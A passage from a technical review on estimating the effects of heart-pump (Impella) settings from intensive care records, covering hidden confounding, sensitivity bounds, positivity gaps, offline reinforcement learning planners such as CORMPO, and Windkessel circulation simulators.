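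The earlier example with two pump decisions shows the effect. In it, 175 of 1,000 patients had the high setting twice, with a mean MAP of 71.4, and the worst-case interval for high-high is 45.5 to 103.3. Under the assumption of Alvarez and Ferrando, the calculation starts at the second decision. Among patients who were stable after a high start, a quarter had the high setting again, with a MAP of 80. The rest could have had any MAP from 40 to 110 under that setting, so the average for stable patients is between 50 and 102.5. Among unstable patients, three quarters had the high setting again, and the average is between 55 and 72.5.

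The calculation then returns to the first decision. Half of all patients started high, and 80 percent of them became stable. The other half might all have become stable after a high start, or none might have, so if every patient had started high, between 40 and 90 percent would have become stable. The most extreme combinations give an interval from 50.5 to 99.5. If the analyst knows that a coin toss decided the first setting, the share is exactly 80 percent and the interval narrows to 51 to 96.5. Alvarez and Ferrando prove that such limits are exact under their assumption. If a setting never occurs in some state, the records put no limit on what would have followed.

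The assumption fits few of the things clinicians notice. A patient who looks frail at ten o'clock, for example, will still look frail at eleven. Alvarez and Ferrando themselves exclude chronic frailty, and Bruns-Smith (2022) writes in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* that the unrecorded variables of interest in medicine are almost always highly persistent.

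### Capping the influence of the unrecorded factor

In a sensitivity model, the analyst chooses a number that limits how strong the unrecorded factor can be. *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (Tan, 2023) applies this limit to changes in the odds of treatment. Suppose half of the patients with some history go to P4 and half stay at P6, so the odds of P4 are 1 to 1. With a limit of 2, knowing how a patient would respond to P4 could at most double or halve these odds, so the patient's chance of going to P4 would be between 33 and 67 percent.

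The same cap limits how different the two groups can be. Any given MAP at P4 can be at most twice as common, and at least half as common, among patients who stayed at P6 as among those who went to P4. Suppose that half the patients at P4 have a MAP of 75 and half have 61, a mean of 68. In the worst case allowed, only 25 percent of the patients who stayed at P6 would have had 75 at P4, and 75 percent would have had 61, a mean of 64.5. The average over everyone is then 66.3, compared with 69.8 in the best case.

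The interval from 66.3 to 69.8 is much narrower than the worst-case interval for the same patients, 54 to 89. With a cap of 1, which means no unmeasured confounding, the interval shrinks to the single value 68. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) describes this behaviour for a broad class of sensitivity models.

The records don't show what the cap should be. Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the doctors who made the decisions, and reporting the cap at which the conclusion would change. In the example, the average MAP at P4 stays above 65 for caps up to 7, so only a very strong unrecorded factor could overturn the conclusion that P4 is safe on average. But even a very large cap only changes how common the recorded outcomes are. If some of the patients who stayed at P6 would have dropped to a MAP of 45 at P4, but no patient recorded at P4 did,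 the model leaves out that possibility.

Over several decisions, the caps multiply. For four decisions, *When Treatments Spill Over* (2026) gives a range of Γ⁻⁴ to Γ⁴ for the factor by which a patient's weight can be wrong, where Γ is the cap per decision. A cap of 1.1 allows a factor of 1.5 after four decisions, 2.6 after ten, and about 5,300 after the 90 ten-second steps of the pump model. A cap of 2 allows a factor of 16 after four decisions. The interval widens more slowly than these factors grow, because the weights must still have the correct average.

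Namkoong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a treatment that has no effect. Half of the patients will recover whatever happens. At every decision, clinicians treat the patients who will recover with a probability of 59 percent and the others with a probability of 41 percent, because they sense something that they don't record. Half of all patients get the treatment at each step, and the records contain nothing else that distinguishes the two groups. Among patients treated every time, the recovery rate is 59 percent after one decision, 80 percent after four and 97 percent after ten. If every patient were always treated, 50 percent would recover, and collecting more data would not correct the error.

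In 2020, two groups reached different conclusions about whether useful bounds are possible over many steps. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, computed them for an unlimited horizon, whereas Namkoong and colleagues got informative bounds only when the unrecorded factor influenced a single decision. Bruns-Smith traced the difference to their assumptions about that factor, which Kallus and Zhou assumed was drawn afresh at each step and Namkoong and colleagues allowed to persist.

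Bruns-Smith compared the two assumptions on standard test problems, with an unrecorded factor that influenced only the first decision. On a problem with 20 steps, the existing policy scored −18.2 and a new policy −15.7 when the analysis ignored the factor. If the factor was assumed to be new at each step, the new policy's guaranteed score was −16.0, still better than the existing policy's. If the factor could persist, the guaranteed score was −64.5, too low to be useful. This second bound remained unusable when Bruns-Smith gave both methods the same cap, which they normally define differently. Even with a new factor at each step, the bounds moved further from the unconfounded value as the number of steps grew.

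Conclusions hold up better when the unrecorded knowledge affects only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues simulated sepsis patients whose first treatment with antibiotics depended on an unrecorded factor, after which the care team followed protocols based on recorded measurements. Their bounds showed that giving antibiotics at the start was better than withholding them for any cap up to 5.6, above the true cap of 5. A simpler bound, which multiplies the weights by the cap, no longer supported this conclusion at a cap of 1.75. A ward would resemble this simulation if a doctor judged from the bedside when to start weaning a patient from the pump and a written protocol governed every later step.

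Tan's model covers treatments that are on or off. *Sensitivity Analysis for Marginal Structural Models* (2022) extends the approach to treatments with many levels or continuous doses, such as pump levels and infusion rates. One of its models assumes that the unrecorded factor affects only a fraction of the patients, which would suit a ward where staff occasionally override the protocol.

### Reconstructing the missing factor

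A bolder approach estimates the missing factor from the treatments themselves. *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018), by Yixin Wang and David Blei, introduced this method, called the "deconfounder", for patients who receive several treatments at once. If doctors often give two drugs together and the records don't explain why, an unrecorded condition is probably the reason. The method fits a statistical model in which a hidden variable explains all such patterns, then adjusts for each patient's estimated value of that variable as if it were a recorded confounder.

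*Time Series Deconfounder* (Bica, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2019) extended this to treatments over time. A recurrent network computes a substitute confounder at each step from the patient's history. It is trained so that the treatments at that step are independent of each other given the substitute and the current measurements. An outcome model, such as the recurrent marginal structural network, then receives the substitute as an extra input. The method still assumes that no unrecorded factor influences only one of the treatments.

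In Bica and colleagues' simulations with 5,000 patients and three treatments, the errors with the substitute were close to those of a model that saw the true hidden factor. When they removed a confounder that influenced only one treatment, the errors were about as large as without any correction. In records of 6,256 intensive care patients who could receive antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, the substitute reduced the recurrent network's error for the next day's blood pressure by 6 to 11 percent. That test scored predictions for the treatments that doctors actually chose. As with the thousand pump patients, better forecasts for those treatments don't show that the confounding is gone.

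Another limit is that the network computes the substitute from the recorded history, so the substitute can't contain any information that the full history lacks. It can help an outcome model that uses the history badly, but if two patients have identical records and only one looks grey, both get the same substitute, apart from random noise.

The original idea drew criticism from several statisticians. Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, give a simple case in which it fails. In medical terms, suppose that half of the patients will do well regardless of treatment, and that doctors can sense which ones. They give these patients exactly one of two drugs, chosen by coin toss. They give the others both drugs or neither, again by coin toss. The records then look like this:

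| First drug | Second drug | Patient does well | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 25% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 25% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 25% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 25% |

Each drug on its own is unrelated to how patients do. The two drugs are also unrelated to each other, so there is no pattern between them for a hidden variable to explain, and the method finds nothing to correct. Neither drug does anything, yet one drug appears to cure everybody and two drugs appear to cure nobody. For a single time step, the example also meets the stated conditions of the main theorem of Bica and colleagues but contradicts its conclusion.

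In *The Blessings of Multiple Causes: A Reply to Ogburn et al.*, Wang and Blei (2019) responded to earlier objections by insisting that the foundations were intact. They added that the treatments must determine the hidden variable almost exactly, which requires a large number of treatments. In 2020 they proposed new assumptions, and Ogburn and colleagues agreed that these are enough to control for confounding. But if the treatments determine the hidden variable, patients with the same value of it can have had only some combinations of treatments, so for many combinations there are no patients to compare. *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019) likewise concludes that the method can't identify effects without further restrictions, which may severely limit its use.

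Wang and Blei's reply also advises against using the deconfounder when one treatment causes another, as in a time series. Bica and colleagues partly address this by accounting for earlier treatments through the history. However, their data have one row per day, so the history doesn't capture one treatment leading to another on the same day. For example, a patient may need sedation for the ventilator, which lowers the blood pressure, so the patient then needs a vasopressor.

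The method learns from the relationship between treatments, and Ghosheh and colleagues point out that it fails if there is only one treatment at each step. It therefore cannot work for a pump patient whose log contains the P-level but no drugs.

### Variation that has nothing to do with the patient

If something unrelated to the patient's condition sometimes decides the setting, the analyst can use that variation without knowing what the staff saw. Suppose two doctors alternate on night duty and the rota is set without regard to the patients. Dr A lowers the pump to P4 for 70 percent of patients with a certain history, and Dr B for 30 percent. Their patients are alike on average, including in everything nobody recorded.

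Suppose the mean MAP of all Dr A's patients, whatever their level, is 1.6 mmHg lower than that of all Dr B's patients. The two groups differ by 40 percentage points in the use of P4, so the effect of P4 is −1.6 / 0.4 = −4 mmHg. Economists call the rota an instrumental variable. Using the rota this way differs from adjusting for the physician as a confounder, which can increase the error from a missing confounder.

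The calculation assumes that the doctor on duty affects MAP only through the pump level, so it fails if Dr A also gives more fluid. Provided that no patient would get P4 from Dr B but not from Dr A, the result describes only the patients whose level depends on who is on duty. A patient whom both doctors would keep at P6 contributes nothing to the −4.

An instrument can also narrow worst-case bounds. If each doctor sees half of the patients, 50 percent go to P4 overall, and the interval for the average MAP at P4 is 35 mmHg wide. The interval from Dr A's patients alone is 21 mmHg wide, and it also holds for the average over all patients because the rota makes Dr A's patients representative. *Nonparametric Bounds for Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Treatment Rules* (Hruza, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) uses instruments in this way to bound the average outcome of a rule that assigns treatments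 by patient characteristics.

Comparing patients before and after a protocol change within one ward works better than comparing wards, because wards usually admit different patients. For example, if a ward starts weaning at a MAP of 70 instead of 75 on 1 March, similar patients in February and March get different settings, as long as nothing else changed at the same time.

Randomising the setting removes the need to search for such accidents. Where the team would accept either P5 or P4 for a patient, a computer could choose between them at random at each weaning step and log the probability it used. The analyst then knows each probability exactly and can calculate the weights without modelling how clinicians choose. With three steps and two options there are eight plans, so 800 patients give about 100 per plan. Nobody can randomise a patient to a level that the team considers dangerous, and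 staff must be free to override the computer. If they override it for unrecorded reasons, the confounding returns, so the analyst has to compare patients by the level the computer chose rather than the level they received.

### Automatic controllers

A device that sets its own level might seem to solve the problem without an experiment. Suppose a pump controller reads MAP from its sensor every ten seconds and chooses the level by a fixed rule, and a log records every reading and every level. The controller has no information about grey skin or an operation planned for the afternoon. Its choices depend only on recorded information, so there is no unmeasured confounding.

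The log has to contain everything the controller used, in the form in which it used it. Namkoong and colleagues note that even automated policies in technology firms depend on features that nobody logs. A controller may smooth its readings, ignore a sensor it treats as faulty, or behave differently after a software update. If it reacted to a brief dip that disappears in the ten-second averages of Sun and colleagues, the model's data would not include the reason for its choice, which would reintroduce confounding. Staff also decide which patients to put on automatic control, when to switch it off and what target to set, often for reasons they don't record.

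Positivity fails if the controller's rule has no randomness, even when the log is complete. If the controller always chooses P8 when MAP is below 60 and P5 otherwise, the log records everything that determines its choices, but patients with the same MAP never get different settings. The ward protocol that raised the pump whenever MAP dropped below 60 had the same problem. Clinicians do vary their choices for similar patients, but partly for reasons missing from the records.

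Patients near the threshold can still be compared. Whether a sensor reads 59.8 or 60.2 is mostly chance, so patients just below and just above 60 are alike, and the difference in their outcomes estimates the effect of P8 against P5 for patients with a MAP of about 60. It does not estimate the effect for patients at 50 or 75. Using two versions of the software, with thresholds of 60 and 65, would extend the comparison to patients between those values, who would get P8 from one version and P5 from the other.

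Randomising a few decisions would fill the gap more generally. The controller could choose a neighbouring level at random in, say, 5 percent of its decisions and log that it did so. These choices would be unrelated to anything about the patient, recorded or not. Only neighbouring levels would be tried, because they carry the least risk, so the log would soon contain good evidence about using P7 instead of P8 but still none about P3.

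## What happens when the proposed setting was rarely or never used?

A controller that tries only neighbouring levels produces no evidence about P3 for a patient it keeps at P8. Ordinary records have similar gaps because clinicians avoid some settings for some patients. The positivity assumption fails in these gaps, but a trained model still returns a prediction that looks like any other.

### Never used or merely unseen

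Some settings are missing from the data because a rule excludes them. The weaning protocol in *Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support in Cardiogenic Shock Patients after Cardiac Procedures* stops at P2, because below that level blood can flow backward through the pump into the ventricle. A hospital that follows it would have no records of patients weaned to P1, however long it collected data. Others are missing by chance. Clinicians may occasionally choose P3 for a recovering patient with a MAP of 75, but a small database may not contain such a case.

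Statisticians call a gap like the one at P1 a structural (or deterministic) violation of positivity, and a gap like the one at P3 a practical (or stochastic) violation. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, explain the difference with an invented dataset of 15 people who have the same characteristics and all received the treatment. They may come from a population in which such people always receive it, or from one in which 1 percent do not. In the second population, 86 percent of samples of 15 would also contain only treated people, so the data can't show which population these 15 came from. Telling the two apart requires knowing how doctors choose whom to treat.

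More records can eventually fill a practical gap but not a structural one. If the patient's state includes continuous measurements such as MAP, practical gaps remain even with more records, so analysts have to assume something about how similar patients respond.

### Half a million plans

If staff choose one of nine levels every hour, there are 9⁶ = 531,441 possible plans for six hours. The records of Tumay and colleagues contain about 4,100 separate six-hour stretches. Even if every stretch followed a different plan, they would cover less than 1 percent of the possible plans. Many actually repeat a few plans, because the level usually stays the same for at least an hour.

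Hess and colleagues point out that the chance of observing a particular sequence of settings falls exponentially with its length. This affects weighting most, because weighting relies on patients who followed the whole plan. Simulating forward with the g-formula can combine patients who each followed part of it. If one patient went from P6 to P5 and another from P5 to P4, together they provide evidence about the plan P6, P5, P4. This works only if the recorded state contains everything in the history that matters, so that the second patient can stand in for the first. Staff must also have sometimes chosen each level in the plan for patients in the state that the plan would have led to by that point.

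### Two worlds with identical records

The earlier example with two pump decisions has such a gap if clinicians turn the pump up for every unstable patient. With 40 percent of patients stable after a low start, the average for low-low then has an unknown in it:

0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × (MAP of unstable patients at the low setting)

If these patients' MAP would be 55 under the proposed setting, the average is 63. If it would collapse to 35 because their hearts can't cope without more support, the average is 51. The records are the same in either case, because none of these patients received that setting. Unlike hidden confounding, this problem would remain even if the records included every fact the clinicians used.

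Three simple models show where a prediction comes from in this situation. All of them reproduce the recorded averages exactly.

| Model | MAP for unstable patients at the low setting | Average for low-low |
|---|---|---|
| Adds one effect for stability and one for the setting | 55 | 63 |
| Decision tree that splits patients by stability, then by setting | 60 | 66 |
| Decision tree that splits patients by setting, then by stability | 75 | 75 |

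The additive model estimates from stable patients that the low setting lowers pressure by 5 mmHg, so it subtracts 5 from the 60 that unstable patients have at the high setting and predicts 55. The tree that splits by stability was fitted to unstable patients only at the high setting, so it predicts 60 for them whatever the setting. The other tree was fitted to only stable patients at the low setting, so it predicts 75 for everyone there. The predictions differ only because the models have different architectures, and the additive model is right in one of the two worlds by luck.

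### Between the used levels and beyond them

Suppose patients with a certain history have an average MAP of 71 at P5 and 75 at P7, and staff never used P6 for them. Few clinicians would object to an estimate of 73 at P6. The estimate depends on smoothness, the assumption that a small change in the setting causes only a small change in the response.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, turn this assumption into bounds. Instead of trusting a model where it has no data, they assume that the true average outcome changes by at most L per unit of distance, and they calculate the lowest and highest values that this allows. They measure distance between patients, but the same calculation works for pump levels. With L in mmHg per level, the two known averages give these ranges:

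| Level | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P6, between the used levels | 73 | 72 to 74 | 71 to 75 |
| P4, one level below them | 69 to 73 | 68 to 74 | 67 to 75 |
| P2, three levels below them | 65 to 77 | 62 to 80 | 59 to 83 |

The range of possible answers is narrow at P6, even with a generous L, because there are known values on both sides. At P2 there are known values on only one side, so the range widens with every step away from the data. L must be at least 2, since MAP rises by 4 mmHg over two levels in the records, but the records can't show whether it stays that small below P5. Khan and colleagues therefore suggest varying L to see how much the conclusion depends on it.

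A what-if question can also fall outside the data when each of its parts is common. A MAP of 55 and P2 each occur often in the records, but hardly ever together. This happens easily when there are several settings. *Exploring the effects of mechanical ventilator settings with modified vector-valued treatment policies* (Jiang, Crooke and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.86 in ventilator patients between two airway pressures, the peak during a breath and the plateau when airflow pauses at its end. Lowering one without the other would soon produce combinations that almost no patient had.

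### Where more speed stops helping

Assuming a smooth response is least safe where the body's response changes abruptly, as it does when a heart pump runs short of blood. An Impella can only pump blood that reaches the left ventricle. If it removes blood faster than the lungs deliver it, the chamber empties and can block the inlet, which clinicians call suction. *A scenario of left ventricular assist device suction mimicking external compression* describes suction with a surgically implanted pump, in which the chamber collapses around the tube that drains it and the pump's flow and power typically drop.

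Yokota, Maruhashi and colleagues (2025), in *Impella preserves haemodynamics with adequate stressed blood volume*, studied goats in ventricular fibrillation, a state in which the ventricles quiver without pumping. In six goats with enough blood volume, arterial pressure averaged 27 mmHg with the pump at P0, 58 at P4 and 72 at P8. The researchers kept the pump at P4 in another goat and removed 100 mL of blood every minute. After the fourth removal, the flow through its lungs fell to about 0.1 litres per minute and the pump went into suction. The response to P4 therefore depended on how well the heart was filled.

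Poor filling can also result from high resistance in the blood vessels of the lungs. In *The impact of ECPELLA on haemodynamics and global oxygen delivery*, Matsushita, Saku and colleagues (2024) simulated patients with an Impella and a second machine that pumps blood from the veins to the arteries. When both ventricles were weak and lung resistance was high, raising the Impella level caused suction and kept Impella flow below 1.6 litres per minute.

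The highest usable pump setting can change quickly in one patient. *Optimizing Perioperative Care for Ventricular Tachycardia Ablation in High-Risk Patients* (Jaganathan, Devarapalli and Kumar, 2024) reports the case of a 72-year-old man treated with the larger Impella 5.5. On the day surgeons implanted it, the pump delivered more than 3 litres per minute at P6 before a suction alarm led the team to choose P4. After a procedure on his heart rhythm, he bled and went into shock. When the team tried P6 again, suction began immediately. P5 also set off the alarm, so they went back to P4.

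A model trained mostly on well-filled patients would predict a higher pressure at P6 for this man. The records contain few examples that would correct this prediction, because staff undo such a change within minutes. Tumay and colleagues treat the mean level over each hour as the clinician's choice, so an hour spent at P4 except for five minutes at P6 is recorded as 4.2, almost the same as a full hour at P4.

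### Finding the gaps

The usual check uses the choice model that weighting also needs to estimate each recorded patient's probability of receiving the proposed setting. The analyst then plots these probabilities, and many values near zero indicate a gap. The plot should cover patients similar to the one in question, because a plot of the whole ward can look reassuring even if one group never received the setting.

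*A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) notes that a structural gap always leaves a practical gap in the sample, so the plot alone can't show whether a gap is structural or only practical. For continuous settings such as infusion rates, *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) adds that the result depends on how the analyst estimates the density, since exact rates rarely repeat.

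The choice model can also hide a gap. A simple logistic regression fitted to the data of Zivich and colleagues gives the group of 15 about a 6 percent chance of going untreated, although all of them were treated, because it infers this chance from the other groups. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, gives similar results if each final branch must contain at least ten people. If the minimum is five, it can estimate the chance as zero, which makes the gap visible.

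Another common check is the effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted patients would give as much information as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The table applies it to the low-low plan in the pump example, for three versions of the clinicians' behaviour. Of the 500 patients who start low, 300 become unstable. Of the 200 stable patients, 150 stay on the low setting, each with a weight of 2.67.

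| Unstable patients left on the low setting | Weight of each | Patients who followed low-low | Effective sample size | Sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 8 | 225 | 170 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 200 | 153 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 0 | none | 150 | 150 | 400 |

When clinicians leave three unstable patients on the low setting, those three have to represent 600 people, and the 153 patients on that setting have an effective sample size of only 8. When clinicians leave none, the effective sample size rises to 150, because no patients with large weights remain. That is almost as high as when 75 unstable patients were on the low setting. The sum of the weights does show the problem, because it should be close to 1,000, the number of patients in the study. The weighted mean of the 150 remaining patients is 75, but the plan's true average is 63 or 51.

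A model's own uncertainty estimate may not reveal the gap either. Suppose the standard deviation within each cell of the pump example is 5 mmHg. The additive model, fitted to the 500 patients who started low, then gives a 95 percent interval of about 53 to 57 for its prediction for unstable patients at the low setting, even in the world where the true value is 35. The interval measures how much the prediction would change with another sample of patients, assuming the additive form is correct. Training many copies of the model on resampled patients would give the same false confidence, because every copy would fill the gap in the same way.

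### Giving more weight to patients with a real choice

Hess and colleagues use overlap weighting, in which a patient's weight for one decision between P6 and P4 is the probability of P6 times the probability of P4. A patient with a 50 percent chance of each has a weight of 0.25. If staff choose P4 for only 2 percent of such patients, the weight is 0.02, about a thirteenth as much. No patient has an enormous weight, so estimates are steadier. But the model learns least about patients for whom one of the options was unusual, although it still returns predictions for them.

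Averages over plans with several steps are harder to interpret. McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds*, weight patients by how likely each of two plans would have been for them in the states each plan would have produced. Because no patient can follow both plans at once, no experiment could check the resulting effect and no hospital could implement the corresponding policy.

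The method also works only if the two plans lead to partly similar states. If every patient held at P8 became stable and every patient held at P4 became unstable, the formula would return zero even if the plans produced very different pressures. McClean and Díaz don't claim their effect is always preferable to one a hospital could implement.

### Asking about a smaller change

A modified treatment policy adjusts the setting that staff would have chosen instead of imposing a fixed one, for example "one level lower than the team chose, but never below P2". *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (Hoffman, Salazar-Barreto and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule that shortens lung operations by 15 minutes if they last more than an hour.

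Setting everyone to P4 requires that every kind of patient had some chance of P4, including those whom nobody would take below P8. The shifted plan requires only that where staff chose P8, they sometimes chose P7 for patients with the same history. A uniform shift still fails at the edge of the range, which is why the pump rule stops at P2 and the surgery rule leaves short operations unchanged. *Proximal Causal Inference for Modified Treatment Policies* (2025) describes two remedies. Analysts can exclude people whom the shift would push out of range, which limits the population the answer applies to, or gradually reduce the shift near the edge, which complicates the rule.

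Jiang and colleagues used modified policies to compare ways of reducing the energy that a ventilator transfers to the lungs each minute. Their data came from 5,011 intensive care patients treated between 2001 and 2012. Reducing energy by lowering airway pressures appeared to reduce deaths more than reducing it by the same amount through smaller breaths. The researchers chose old data because ventilator guidelines changed around 2015 and practice has probably varied less since. Records contain less evidence about alternative settings when clinicians follow the same guideline more closely.

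The predicted outcome under a modified policy is usually an average over a population, so a clinician can't use it to predict what P3 would do to a patient now at P8. Estimating it also requires a stronger version of the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. According to Hoffman and colleagues, the records must include the common causes of the current and later settings, as well as the common causes of the current setting and the patient's later condition.

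When several settings change together, even small shifts can produce combinations that the data don't cover. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, object to solving this by changing the population or the policy, and they keep the original question. Where the shifted settings have enough data, they estimate the average as usual. Elsewhere, they calculate bounds from the nearest point with enough data and a limit on how fast the response can change.

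For example, suppose that shifting the pump down by one level keeps 80 percent of patients within the used range, with an average MAP of 72. The other 20 percent end up one level outside it, and the average MAP at the nearest used level is 68. If MAP changes by at most 3 mmHg per level, the average for those 20 percent is between 65 and 71, and the average for all patients is between 70.6 and 71.8. The interval is narrow because only a fifth of patients leave the range, and only by one level. Koo and colleagues applied the method to pesticide exposure among women in California's Salinas Valley. They reached a different conclusion about whether a poorly supported reduction in exposure affected the risk of high blood pressure than an analysis that assumed positivity did.

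### Keeping a planner close to the data

Gaps in the data are especially dangerous when a program searches for the best plan, because it will find the settings whose results the model most overestimates. Tumay and colleagues tried to prevent this in CORMPO, their November 2025 method for weaning patients from heart pumps. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which rule for choosing actions earns the highest total score. The score rewards a safe MAP, heart rate and pulsatility (how much the pressure varies with each heartbeat). The rule chooses a pump level from P2 to P9 once an hour.

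The records contain few unstable patients at low pump levels, so a planner could easily learn something false about exactly the patients whom weaning might harm. CORMPO estimates how densely the records cover each combination of patient state and level, and it changes the score to

score − λ × (τ − log density)

where τ is a threshold and λ sets the size of the penalty. Combinations below the threshold lose points and those above it gain some. With the λ of 0.005 that the researchers used on real data, a combination 22,000 times less dense than the threshold loses 0.05 points, while the basic score runs from −2 to 2. Only extremely sparse combinations therefore cost much. The researchers also subtracted points for changes of more than two levels, which may have restrained the planner more.

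Earlier methods penalise a planner where the model is uncertain. Tumay and colleagues object that this confuses noisy responses with missing data, so the planner avoids well-documented states where patients' responses vary a lot. When they added noise to simulated records, the score of MOPO, which uses an uncertainty penalty, fell by 10.6 percent, while that of their own method, CORMPO, fell by less than 0.1 percent.

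On real data, CORMPO scored 0.69, compared with 0.56 for the clinicians' own choices and 0.53 for the best competing method. The choice of density estimator matters a great deal, since a version with a different one scored 0.52, below the clinicians' score.

These scores come from a digital twin, a model that Tumay and colleagues trained on the same collection of records to predict how patients respond to each level. They also used the twin to choose CORMPO's settings, including λ. An error in the twin's predictions for unstable patients at low levels could therefore make a harmful rule look good, and nothing in the evaluation would reveal it. When the researchers ran the clinicians' real decisions through the twin, the scores were mostly better than those the patients had achieved, by up to 60 percent.

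They preferred the twin to weighting because weights become arbitrarily large in sparse regions, where the choice model is also least accurate. But the twin has its own difficulty with changes of level. The table shows the mean absolute error across all 12 signals, for stretches in which the level stayed the same over two hours and for stretches in which it changed:

| Model | Level unchanged | Level changed |
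|---|---|---|
| Neural process, the type of model that Sun and colleagues used | 6.83 | 14.31 |
| State space model | 7.49 | 10.65 |
| The digital twin | 4.90 | 7.47 |

The twin was the most accurate in both cases, but its error was about 50 percent higher when the level changed, and the neural process's error more than doubled. Part of the increase may be because staff change the level when patients' conditions are changing too. Even these higher errors were measured only on changes that clinicians were willing to make.

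Tumay and colleagues prove that CORMPO's real performance can't fall far below its penalised score in the model. The proof assumes that the model's error is at most a constant plus an amount proportional to how far the log density falls below the threshold. Suction could break this assumption, since a patient slightly outside the familiar range may respond completely differently.

### Declining to answer

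A tool can also withhold the prediction when too few similar patients received the proposed setting. This avoids presenting a guess as evidence, but someone has to choose the threshold. Tumay and colleagues set theirs for the real data at the 35th percentile of density, so a tool that withheld every prediction below it would do so in roughly a third of ordinary situations. A much lower threshold would allow more predictions based on a handful of patients. The withheld predictions would also be mainly for unusual patients, with whom clinicians have the least experience.

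A tool that lacks data for part of a plan can decline to predict just that part. In the pump example where clinicians turned the pump up for every unstable patient, the outcome of low-low can't be estimated from the records. A tool could still report the stable patients' results at both settings, the share of patients who become unstable after a low start (60 percent), and the average result of the reactive rule that switches unstable patients to high.

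## What can a simulator add to patient records?

When the records contain too few patients at a proposed setting, a tool can calculate the outcome with a mechanistic simulator, which is a set of equations for physiology, instead of withholding an answer. Clinicians can run a simulator under any setting, including one that nobody has tried, but it is hard to know whether the equations hold for a particular patient at that setting.

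### One equation for blood pressure

The simplest useful model of the circulation treats the arteries as a single elastic container:

C dP/dt = Q − P/R

P is the mean arterial pressure, and Q is the total flow of blood into the arteries from the heart and the pump. R is the resistance of the small vessels through which the blood leaves, so P/R is the flow out. C is the compliance, the extra volume the arteries hold for each additional mmHg. If more blood flows in than out, the arteries stretch and the pressure rises until the two flows are equal. The steady pressure is therefore Q × R. With a flow of 5 litres per minute and a resistance of 18 mmHg per litre per minute, it is 90 mmHg.

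Physiologists call this a Windkessel model, from the German for "air chamber". In *Cardiovascular Digital Twins from Physics Based to Data Driven Approaches*, Lwele and Chikweto (2026) describe larger versions that connect many such containers like an electrical circuit, with pressure in place of voltage and flow in place of current. These models run fast enough for real-time use, but they average over space, so they can't represent pressure waves travelling along an artery or disturbed flow at a narrowing.

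Now suppose that staff turn the pump down and it delivers 0.7 litres per minute less. The new pressure depends on what the body does next:

| Response of the body | Flow (L/min) | Resistance | Steady MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 18 | 77.4 |
| The heart pumps 0.4 more | 4.7 | 18 | 84.6 |
| The blood vessels tighten | 4.3 | 20 | 86.0 |
| The heart weakens and pumps 0.7 less | 3.6 | 18 | 64.8 |

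The same equation gives all four results, which range from a mild dip to a pressure just below 65, depending on the assumed response of the body.

The equation is also little help in predicting timing. With a compliance of 1.33 mL per mmHg, a standard value in such models, the pressure completes about 97 percent of its change within five seconds. A clinician asking about the next 15 minutes mostly wants to know how Q and R will change after that, and the equation takes both as given. Larger simulators calculate these changes with additional equations for the reflexes that control the heart and blood vessels. But those equations have their own constants, and the reflexes of a patient in shock may not follow them.

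A simulator reproduces only the effects its developers included. The one-equation model has no ventricle that could run empty, so increasing pump flow always raises pressure and never causes suction. Suction did occur in the simulated patients of Matsushita and colleagues, because their model includes the filling of the left ventricle.

A simulator therefore replaces missing data with an assumed law. In the example where clinicians turned the pump up for every unstable patient, nobody could tell from the records whether those patients would have had a MAP of 55 or 35 at the low setting. A simulator calculates one value from its law. That value has a better basis than a neural network's guess, because physiologists derived the law partly from experiments in which they chose the settings themselves, as Yokota and colleagues did with their goats. Some parts of the law are more certain than others.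 In every patient, blood that enters the arteries must either leave them or stretch them, but a constant resistance is only an approximation, and how far a particular patient's heart will compensate is largely a guess.

### Fitting the equations to one patient

The constants differ between patients, so a simulator needs some of the patient's own data. If staff know the total flow, they can easily estimate resistance by dividing the pressure by the flow. Compensation is harder to estimate because it only shows when something changes.

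Suppose an earlier step from P8 to P6 removed 0.7 litres per minute of pump flow, and the patient's MAP fell from 90 to 84.6. If the resistance stayed at 18, the heart made up 0.4 litres per minute of the lost flow. Going from P6 to P4 removes another 0.7. The model predicts a MAP of 79.2 if the heart makes up 0.4 again, and 72 if it has no reserve left. The patient's response to the earlier step doesn't show how much reserve remains.

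*Med-Real2Sim* (Kuang, Dean and colleagues, 2024) fits a fuller model to an ultrasound video of the patient's heart. The model tracks the pressures in the left ventricle, left atrium, aorta and arteries, as well as the total flow. Its valves let blood through in one direction only, and its ventricle stiffens and relaxes with every beat. Fourteen constants describe a patient. Ultrasound shows volumes but not pressures, so measuring the pressures that determine these constants would require a catheter in the heart.

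The researchers ran the equations for 3,840 artificial patients and used the results to train a small neural network to calculate the ventricle's largest and smallest volumes from the constants. They then froze this network and trained a second one on real videos. The second network estimates seven of the constants from a video, and the frozen one converts them into the two volumes. Training reduces the difference between these volumes and the ones physicians had measured, so it doesn't require the true constants.

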